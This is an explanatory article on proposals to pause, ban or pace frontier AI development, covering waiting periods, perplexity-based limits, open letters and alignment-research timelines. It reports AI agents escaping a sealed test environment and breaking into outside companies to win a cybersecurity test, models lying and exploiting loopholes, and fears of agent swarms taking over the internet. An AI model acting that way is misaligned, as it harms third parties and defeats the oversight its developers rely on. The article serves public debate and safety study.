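# Pausing or slowing frontier AI development: the arguments for and against

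## What would be slowed, and the forms a slowdown can take

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. A few companies build them, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and eventually the heads of some of those companies have proposed deliberately slowing or stopping the work so that safety methods can catch up. The proposals range from halting large training runs everywhere, possibly for decades, to keeping a single company from using its newest model for one kind of work for two weeks. People who argue about "a pause" often have different proposals in mind, so this section begins with how developers make these systems and which parts of the process anyone could slow.

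### How developers make frontier models

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on hundreds of billions to trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers have the network predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) throughout an enormous body of text and computer code. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks most of the intelligence comes from this stage. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) describes the many other techniques of modern AI as ways of harnessing what pretraining has already produced.

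The most important of those other techniques is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as fixing a bug or proving a theorem, a person or an automated system scores the attempts, and training then makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. Developers use it to get models to reason at length before answering and to work as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser. All training after pretraining is called post-training. Inference is running a finished model, for customers or for the company's own staff.

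All of this takes compute, the amount of calculation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP; one addition or multiplication is one operation). The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The Berkeley statistician William Fithian told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months.

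Developers keep finding methods that reach the same capability with less compute. This algorithmic progress weakens any limit set as a fixed number of operations, because a model that fits under the limit next year will be more capable than one that fits under it today. Scher and colleagues concede that by the time their proposed treaty took effect, models at its limit might be much more capable than current models of that size.

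### AI that speeds up AI research

Much of AI research consists of writing code, running experiments and reading the results, and models now do a good share of it. Anthropic's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The figure is the company's own, and more code need not mean proportionally more progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and that Anthropic let in as an outside assessor in October 2026, reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. OpenAI's pretraining scores also improved steeply in 2026, but the company credits mainly long-term spending on research and compute, and automation only in part.

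If the trend continued far enough, AI systems would build better AI systems, which would then do the same. This process is called recursive self-improvement, and the very fast rise in capability it might drive is called an intelligence explosion. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that models cannot yet build their successors without people but could become able to "in the near future". Scientific American reported that Anthropic's warnings on this subject have critics.

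### Alignment and the risk claim

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. It is hard partly because developers reward behaviour that scores well in training, and a system can score well either because it has learned the intended goal or because it has learned to get good scores. Nobody can yet tell which by inspecting the system's weights. Scher and colleagues point out that today's models, especially those trained to reason, exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, despite their developers' best efforts.

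The claim behind most slowdown proposals extends this into the future. Models are getting better at pursuing goals over long stretches of work, and at some point developers may build superintelligence, a system far better than people at all cognitive tasks. If its goals are wrong, it could disempower or kill humanity, and nobody could go back and fix the mistake. Proponents argue that capability is growing faster than the ability to align it, so work on capability should wait. How likely any of this is remains in dispute. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at the top AI conferences in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI outperforms people at every task. Most did not go that high. Some who take the danger seriously still think it manageable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risks can become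 "very small" if developers and governments choose well, and he argues for slowing down rather than stopping.

### Five questions that define a slowdown

A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the rate at which frontier capability grows. A pause is a slowdown that stops a defined activity, such as large training runs, for a time or until someone meets a condition. Pacing lets development continue at a limited rate. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the research group AI Futures Project, defines it as "moderating the time" at which AIs above a given capability level appear in a given jurisdiction. These definitions are too general to support or oppose until a proposal answers five questions.

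A slowdown can bind one company, every frontier company in a country, or every country, and objections to one of these often don't apply to another. Amodei calls a pause undesirable partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The blogger thezvi, who wants stronger measures, reads this as an objection to an American pause that China does not join, and asks Amodei to say whether he would want a pause that included everybody.

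A rule could limit chip production, the compute used in one training run, research into better algorithms, a model's measured capability, the use of new models in research, or release to customers. Compute is the easiest to count, but better algorithms let developers train more capable models within the same limit. Measured capability is more closely tied to the danger, but developers must at least partly train a model before anyone can measure its capability. Release is the least closely tied to the danger, since a company may still use an unreleased model internally.

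Slowdowns differ in what triggers them. Some start as soon as the parties agree. Others start only when a model reaches a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which a developer or regulator must act. A company's promise to pause if a model crosses such a threshold is an if-then commitment.

Proposals for a pause often specify how long it would last or what would end it, but not both. A pause with a fixed term ends on its date whether or not anyone has learned anything in the meantime. A pause that ends only when developers pass a test might be over in a year, or might never end if nobody can pass the test or agree on what passing means.

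Eight proposals differ widely in what they would slow and how. More than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed the open letter of March 2023, which asked for a six-month pause. Signatories of a late 2025 statement asked for a ban on superintelligence, and MIRI's proposed treaty is an attempt to put such a ban into legal terms. Under evaluation-based coordinated pausing, developers test their models for dangerous abilities, and all of them stop certain work when one model fails. More than two dozen academics proposed a "hardwired pause" in an October 2026 working paper. Factories would switch to chips that can run existing models but are useless in practice for training new ones. The other three proposals come from the companies: a legal waiting period that Amodei proposed, a shorter one that Anthropic adopted, and OpenAI's capability limits.

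| Proposal | Who is bound | What is limited | Trigger | How long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | All AI labs | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | None; immediate start | At least six months | The calendar, after the minimum term |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Every developer | Development of superintelligence | None; immediate start | No term | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, plus strong public support |
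| MIRI draft treaty, 2025 | The US, China and as many other states as possible | Training above $10^{24}$ FLOP (ban); training between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ (approval and monitoring); research towards superintelligence | Entry into force | Potentially decades | Solution of the critical alignment problems |
| Evaluation-based coordinated pausing | Developers that join | Certain research and development on dangerous models | One developer's model fails a test | No term | Evidence that the models meet safety thresholds |
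| Hardwired pause, 2026 | The US and China, ideally others | Production of training-capable chips; training on existing ones | Agreement, once each side can check on the other | About 10 years | The calendar |
| Amodei's legal waiting period, 2026 | Frontier companies, by law | Use of a much more capable new model to advance later ones | Completion of such a model | 60 to 90 days at first | The calendar, unless an agency extends it |
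| Anthropic's own waiting period, 2026 | Anthropic | Use of a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones | End of training | 14 days, possibly more later | The calendar |
| OpenAI's evolving limits, 2026 | Frontier developers that agree | Capability, measured by perplexity and other tests | A model reaches the limit | No term | Evidence of sufficient safeguards |

The 2025 statement, the treaty and the hardwired pause would hold the frontier roughly where it is for years. Under either of the two waiting periods, a company could train a model of any size, as long as it waited the required time before using that model to develop the next one.

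### Waiting periods

Amodei distinguishes using AI as an aid in development, which is already routine, from full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human involvement. He wants the law to prevent full recursive self-improvement and suggests a waiting period to do so. For 60 to 90 days after finishing a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities", a company could not use that model to make future frontier models more capable, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and other reporters. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could lengthen the period, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

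When a company finishes a model, its staff use it to write training code, run experiments and suggest design changes for the next one. This help makes the next model arrive sooner, and that model is more helpful in turn. A waiting period delays this use of each new model, and in the meantime researchers must work with the older, weaker one.

The delay the gap causes depends on how much better the new model is at research. As a toy calculation, suppose the research behind the next model would take 180 days with the old model's help, and the new model doubles the pace. With no rule the work takes 90 days. With Anthropic's 14-day wait it takes 97, with a 60-day wait 120, and with a 90-day wait 135. In general, a wait of $W$ days adds $W(1 - 1/s)$ days, where $s$ is the factor by which the new model speeds up the work. If $s$ is ten, the research takes 18 days with no rule and about 31, 72 and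 99 days with the same three waits. So the rule adds little delay while AI is a useful assistant, but nearly the full length of the wait once AI does almost everything, which is when the rule's advocates most want to slow development. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes Amodei comparing the rule to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the chain reaction from running away.

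However fast the AI researchers become, a wait of 60 to 90 days still allows four to six generations of models a year, and a wait of 14 days allows about 26, though in practice large pretraining runs take months and would hold the number down. Those runs can also overlap with the wait, since a company may start its next one on ideas it already has. Somebody must decide what counts as significantly more capable, and a company that moved in small steps might never trigger the rule. Somebody must also police the exemption for safety work, because an experiment on how training shapes behaviour can serve both safety and capability. The rule would still set a minimum time between generations, but it would not limit how capable each generation may be.

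A separate principle in Amodei's outline would let regulators block the training or deployment of models that pass set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to caps on compute and leaves the threshold values to a qualified agency.

Anthropic adopted its 14-day version at the same time, on 30 November 2026. Amodei says the 14 days may be extended and that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. According to Diario TI, he presents the company's steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. Supporters of a ban found the whole package too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes one of them, Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill to outlaw AI "too powerful for humans to control".

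### Limits measured by perplexity

On the same day, OpenAI published a post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, with a different kind of proposal. They want AI companies to agree on a limit to how much more capable than people AI may become. The limit would rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve, and developers could pass each threshold only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Pachocki had made the case for it eight days earlier.

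Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Take a text of $N$ tokens that the model has never seen. At each position the model assigns a probability $p_i$ to the token that really comes next. The log-perplexity, also known as the cross-entropy loss, is the average of the negative logarithms:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Perplexity is $e^L$. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would score $L = 0$. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main evaluation set, a perplexity of 2.7. This means the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and it gave the right token a typical probability of 37%.

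From there the numbers fall slowly, but OpenAI links small drops to large changes in ability. GPT-4, at about 0.91 (a typical probability of 40%), could reason productively in writing before it answered. Below 0.8, the company saw what it calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. A model at about 0.76 (47%) began to solve open mathematical problems that OpenAI had been posing for more than a year, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki suspects that deep learning research could follow the same course as mathematics, with an avalanche of pretraining advances "as soon as 2027". He expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know which. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) makes clear that this range is an extrapolation, not the limit he wants.

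Perplexity has one advantage over compute as a measure for a slowdown. Better algorithms lower a model's perplexity even when the number of operations stays the same, so a limit on perplexity would not weaken as methods improve, as long as the improvements happen in pretraining.

Scores are harder to compare between companies, because the score is an average per token and companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, so that the negative logarithms add up to 900 for both. If one company's software splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other's splits it into 1,200, the first model scores 0.90 and the second scores 0.75. On OpenAI's scale, that is about the difference between GPT-4 and the model that solved open problems in mathematics, but here it comes entirely from how the text was split. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division,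 has suggested reporting bits per byte instead, which divides by the file's length in bytes and removes this particular distortion.

The choice of text matters as much. OpenAI's figures come from a held-out sample of its own internal code, so a rival cannot normally run the test, and a model whose training data happened to resemble that code would look better than it is. Microsoft was able to publish a directly comparable score, 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, because OpenAI let it use the evaluation set and the two companies split text the same way. Suleyman called this a special case.

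A more serious weakness is that perplexity measures a model as it is after pretraining. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model could do far more. Nearly all of that gain came from post-training and from the shift to models that reason before answering. OpenAI's post lists chain-of-thought reasoning, the written working-out that precedes an answer, among the measure's weaknesses, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). A company that reached a perplexity limit could therefore keep improving its models by using its chips for reinforcement learning. This is presumably why Pachocki and Altman both want perplexity used with other measurements, but they have not said which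 ones or how to weigh them.

The proposal is somewhat clearer about what would let developers past the first threshold. Altman and Brockman would judge by monitorability, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing. Developers now rely heavily on reading the model's chain of thought, and Pachocki expects existing auditing methods to get worse as models become more aware of when they are being tested. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. The proposal has a unit of measurement and a kind of exit test, but, as Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, it leaves open where the first limit sits, who checks compliance, and what happens to a company that breaks the rule.

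### What only looks like a slowdown

Many events slow a company down, or appear to, without meeting the definition. The most common is a delayed release. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the launch of Astra's successor after the model did worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Exame cites. Anthropic has also recently held back the general release of new frontier models. Customers have to wait for these models, but the company's staff can still use them to build the next ones unless the company also restricts them internally. Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, which does interrupt the loop as a waiting period would.

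A chip shortage does not meet the definition because nobody chose it. It may slow capability growth more than any voluntary measure, but nobody can lift it in response to evidence of safety. The hardwired pause would create a similar shortage deliberately.

Stopping a training run to repair a fault and then restarting it is ordinary engineering. OpenAI's stop in September 2026 began that way, after an agent escaped the sealed environment in which it was training. The company then also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models while it did safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost". This counts as a pause because it extended beyond the faulty run and OpenAI deliberately used the time for safety. A fault, as well as a capability threshold, can therefore trigger a slowdown.

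The hardest case to classify is a company that delays pretraining its next model while continuing smaller experiments and reinforcement learning on its current one. In a recent example, Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, which it may extend if security and alignment work has not progressed enough. The five questions are easy to answer for such a delay. It binds one company, limits pretraining, was not triggered by an incident, and lasts until a set date or until management is satisfied.

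Whether the six-week delay is a slowdown is less obvious, because the definition depends on how fast capability grows, not on the schedule of one activity. If OpenAI's models could improve for almost three years with little change in pretraining, six weeks without a pretraining run need not slow a company much. The chips set aside for that run could go to reinforcement learning, and experiments that continue in the meantime could make the January run better than the November one would have been. The delay is a slowdown only if a model of a given capability arrives later than it otherwise would have, and that depends on where the chips and people go. Anthropic says that it moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards and will add more than 100, some of them leaders of its capabilities work. If that is right, fewer people are working on making the next model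 more capable, and the delay is probably a real slowdown, though a small one. Without the staff moves, the same delay might not have slowed progress in capability.

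## Calls to pause, prohibit or pace frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's six-week delay came more than three and a half years after the first mass appeal for a pause, and it was far less than the signatories wanted. Most of them worked outside the leading AI companies, and they asked every developer to stop immediately. By the end of 2026, the heads of the two leading companies also wanted slower progress, on their own terms, and many of the outsiders had gone on to demand a ban.

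### A six-month halt, March 2023

Eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats to humanity's survival, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called for a public and verifiable halt to training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The halt was to include all key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly.

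The signatories argued that the labs were racing to build systems that nobody, including their creators, could understand, predict or reliably control. They also cited OpenAI's statement that developers might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and might need to limit how fast they increased compute. They said that point had come.

The Decoder reported at the time that the signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and three researchers from Google's DeepMind. The institute later counted 31,810 signatures.

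No leading lab announced a pause. Altman complained that the letter missed most of the technical nuance and did not explain where a pause was needed, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. He said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he said this to correct an early draft of the letter, not as a concession. Google said in May that it was training its Gemini model. Musk, who had signed the letter, launched an AI company, xAI, in July. That month seven companies made voluntary promises to the White House, such as testing models before release, but none promised to pause. In the last week of the six-month pause the letter had asked for, Anthropic published a commitment to pause if its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards.

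In September 2026, Amodei wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. His argument addresses only the letter's proposal that labs and outside experts use the pause to develop shared safety protocols. The signatories also wanted policymakers to set up regulators, track large pools of compute, build a system of audits and certification, and settle who is liable for harm. That work didn't require stronger models, and Amodei now wants laws that include mandatory audits. But six months would probably have been too short for most of it.

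On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed it, as did Bengio and his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton. Because the statement included no request for action, people with opposing views on a pause could all sign it. By signing, the company leaders publicly accepted that the danger was real without agreeing that they should slow down.

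### A ban with two conditions, October 2025

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter and more radical statement than its 2023 letter. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. The institute counts 134,015 signatures, about four times as many as in 2023. The signatories include Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak, as well as political opponents such as Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, but no head of a leading AI company.

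The 2023 letter set a minimum length for a pause, while the 2025 statement requires developers to persuade scientists and the public before building superintelligence. This condition is vague. The signatories did not name anyone to judge when a consensus exists or define which current projects count as developing superintelligence, so a company could keep training larger models and claim that it was not developing superintelligence.

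In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, the bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place.

### The companies' own staff, summer 2026

Calls from inside the industry began in June 2026, when Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Marina Favaro, a researcher there, wrote that it would be "good for the world" to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. Anthropic began the process of going public the same week, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*.

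A few days later Altman and Pachocki proposed an international organisation that could, among other things, slow frontier development to give safety work time to catch up. They expected AI that does AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* points out that the proposal fits awkwardly with the goals in the same post, which included building an automated AI researcher.

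On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Modal Labs and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and soon afterwards he said the industry might have to pace development so that society could prepare. Similar but less severe incidents came to light at other companies, including Anthropic.

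The change began before the incident. Both companies had raised the idea of slowing down a month earlier, in June, because they were worried about AI that speeds up AI research. The break-ins made an abstract worry concrete and probably made it easier for staff to speak publicly.

On 28 July employees of the companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller labs such as Thinking Machines. There were 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026),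 a software developer who writes about AI. Signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence.

The employees wanted the means to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary", as Nolan (2026) puts it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. Someone who wanted a slowdown the next day could sign, and so could someone who thought one would never be needed but supported the request as a precaution. They also addressed the government rather than their employers, so a company gave up very little by endorsing the statement.

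Anthropic and OpenAI both did so. In its endorsement, quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI placed the need to pace "at some point in the future" and offered to help with work led by the US government. In the same period, according to Inc. Russia, OpenAI still opposed direct state regulation of AI models and preferred checks by independent industry bodies.

Altman gave one reason for hesitating in July, saying the hard part was finding a way to slow down that would not let the largest developers use regulation to shut out competitors and would not look like collusion. He thought much of the concern about safety was justified, but that some people might be using real risks, knowingly or not, to argue for limiting control of the technology to a few companies. That suspicion applies to OpenAI as much as to anyone, and the companies' steps towards the stock market strengthened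 it. But a company can gain from a rule that is needed, so its motive alone does little to settle whether the rule is justified.

The employees' statement contained no mechanism, so other people began to propose their own. The AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2040: Plan A* had put international coordination before serious domestic regulation, spent most of a week drafting ways to start with American rules and extend them abroad later. People had also begun to talk about "pacing" rather than "pausing". In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi quotes the AI safety researcher Daniel Eth, who compares pacing to not bolting onto a car a rocket engine that nobody can turn off.

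### Amodei's three steps, September 2026

In early September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned publicly and accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives. His post drew more than 150 million views. At a meeting that week, Altman told OpenAI's staff that it was open to adjusting its pace, possibly together with other labs, though he conceded that some might refuse. Exame's *Sam Altman diz a funcionários que a OpenAI está aberta a desacelerar* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report of the meeting, contrasts this with Altman's rejection of the 2023 letter.

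On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for an immediate slowdown, having previously wanted only the option of one. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had, in his description, behaved like a fanatical collective, and had gone after targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a comparable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That forecast is his own judgement, and it assumes that capability keeps rising while alignment stays about as poor.

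He proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how it trains its models as well as the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.
- **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult, he wrote, and would need government support.
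- **Global coordination.** The US and other democracies seek agreement with authoritarian governments as far as they can verify compliance.

The steps need not come in this order. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately, regardless of what others did. It could hardly have done the same with the other two steps, which need agreement from competitors or governments. Evaluators do not slow development by themselves, but they let people outside the company check whether it keeps a later promise to slow down.

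According to the essayist Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, rivals Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support within days, and Altman said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. On 14 September Altman wrote that progress would remain fast but should be slower than it could be, because safety cases (documented arguments that a system is safe) and monitoring have real costs. He named two dangers: losing control to AI, and one person or company using AI to impose its views on everyone. He thought companies should do what they could alone before asking for state help. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also welcomed a deliberate pace, according to Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026).

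Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose company sells most of the chips used to train frontier models, did not support Amodei's call for slower development. "Run as fast as you can," he said at a San Francisco conference where Amodei repeated the call, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Trump rejected a slowdown and Beijing called the essay a "Cold War playbook", so the two governments whose cooperation the global step most needed both opposed it.

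### Two proposals on 30 November

Amodei's second essay turned much of the plan into an outline for legislation. He kept the embedded evaluators and added his waiting period and capability thresholds. Companies would also have to assess risks before each new training run, before internal use and before release, and report serious incidents publicly, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Government agencies or organisations they license would run mandatory tests on models for biological and cyber dangers, loss of control and threats to national security.

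*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei arguing that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, which states could exceed. Companies that complied would still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness. In September he had asked companies to volunteer and coordinate, while calling on governments to make evaluators compulsory. He now wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

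He published this eleven days after Anthropic's stock market debut, which raised about $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). By late November the company already had investors' money, and delaying its next model was unlikely to please them, so its talk of slowing down was harder to call a sales pitch to future investors than it had been in June.

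Altman and Brockman, in their post a few hours later, trust careful choices less than Amodei does. They write that even perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, so successful alignment would not by itself remove the need for a limit. They also write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Both points bring OpenAI closer to the 2025 signatories, who wanted scientific consensus and public consent as separate conditions. But the signatories wanted a ban, whereas Altman and Brockman consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

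Critics said Amodei's essay allowed too much. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety nonprofit CivAI, said nothing in it would prevent a dramatic acceleration from today's pace. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocked OpenAI's chief executive for worrying about the speed of something he is building.

### Which requests were met

Companies have come closest to granting the request for embedded evaluators. Anthropic admitted METR in October, and thezvi wrote in *AI #197*, an early December roundup, that OpenAI had followed with at least some form of the arrangement. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from that autumn, advocated similar steps across the industry.

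But the access is narrower than he promised. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi reports that neither company shows evaluators everything an employee would see, because both have intellectual property to protect. This matters for any later agreement, because an evaluator who cannot see the most valuable training methods may be unable to tell whether a company has slowed its work on them.

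Companies had barely begun to coordinate by 30 November, and OpenAI's post is the best evidence for that. In it, Altman and Brockman complain that they make consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other labs work to comparable standards. Constantin recalls that Altman had asked the UN Security Council for shared standards in September. Two months later, the two leading companies published different schemes within hours of each other, with no common limit or way to measure one.

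The employees who made the July request got less than they asked for. The United States and China agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which might help after an accident but gives neither country a way to slow AI development or verify that the other has slowed.

Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI doubts that Anthropic wants the legislation its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes. He says the company's lobbyists have backed one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would override certain state AI laws and let the government block models only when they pose imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei has since promised to make his principles one of his top priorities. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong laws, and suggests that someone write the bill Amodei describes and see whether the company supports it.

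In the first days of December, a former Anthropic employee published another open letter, according to thezvi's roundup. OpenAI had dropped the launch of Astra's successor in September, but by then it had a newer frontier model in use, GPT-6.2 Astra.

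## Whether extra time advances alignment research

The campaigners of 2023 and the company heads of 2026 wanted very different slowdowns, but a main reason for both was that alignment research needs time to catch up with capability. This argument has four premises.

1. Alignment research lowers the chance that advanced AI does serious harm.
2. Research builds up with calendar time, so a later deadline means that researchers finish more of it.
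3. Researchers can do the work while the frontier stands still.
4. What they learn from today's models still holds for stronger ones.

If any of these is false, the argument fails. A pause in which researchers learn nothing can also add risk if other dangers keep growing during it. More likely, each is true to some degree, and the dispute is over how much a month of delay improves safety.

### Whether alignment research lowers risk

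Some of the best evidence comes from companies investigating their own failures. After Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations during tests, the company looked for the cause in the models' training. It found no single root cause, but a fault it calls biased reasoning had become less common from one production model to the next. The company suspects this is because training environments improved. So its researchers can probably reduce a bad behaviour once they know about it.

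Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misalignment that severe. The company has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, which shows whether a model will break the rules to win. Research has therefore made a known failure rarer, but the audits missed one that was unknown at the time. How far that progress outweighs the miss depends on how many dangerous failures are still unknown. Amodei believes that companies can build AI safely and promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes this or how he would find out he was wrong.

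### Why 2026 and not 2023

Amodei's case against a pause in 2023 was that researchers could not have used the time well, because models then could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of serious deception, cheating or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would also use the time to run operations better, test models for longer and advance interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

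The contrary view is that safety researchers were short of time in 2023 too. Some of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own fellowship programme. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested methods for fixing ten kinds of misbehaviour. Several of their tests came from 2023 papers, including those for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and power-seeking. Of the fixes for sycophancy that their AI agents proposed, 98% followed a technique from a 2023 paper. The models of 2023 evidently showed failures worth studying, and researchers found remedies still in use.

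But nobody in 2023 could have studied a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, because nobody had built one. Amodei is right about that, but if companies keep building, someone in 2028 could make the same argument about the models of 2026, that they were too unlike dangerous models to teach researchers much. His position therefore depends on today's models misbehaving in roughly the way that dangerous ones would.

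### Serial and parallel research

Even with plenty to study, a later deadline helps some kinds of research more than others. In parallel research, many people can work at once, for example by trying a hundred variants of a training method. Serial research has to be done in order, because each step depends on what somebody understood in the one before.

Nate Soares of MIRI illustrates the difference with a toy model. Suppose that aligning a very capable AI takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can work on side by side. The other 100 form four chains of 25 years each, and extra people cannot shorten a chain. If researchers could divide the rest of the work perfectly, $N$ of them would need at least

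$$T_{\min} = \max\left(25,\ \frac{1000}{N}\right) \text{ years.}$$

If alignment requires 25 years of sequential work, it will take that long whether 40 researchers work on it or 4,000. They would finish in time if dangerous AI were 26 years away, but not if a discovery brought it two years closer, however much parallel work the discovery made easier. For this reason, Soares rejects a common defence of research that advances both alignment and capability, the claim that it advances alignment more. By the same reasoning, if the field were going to finish a year late, only delaying dangerous AI would help.

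Soares also thinks that alignment researchers don't "stack", because a skilled newcomer usually starts in a new direction instead of adding to a colleague's work. Four times as many people therefore wouldn't finish in a quarter of the time. One reply is that many independent attempts make it more likely that at least one turns out very well. That is a good reason to hire more researchers, but each attempt still takes some minimum number of years to produce results.

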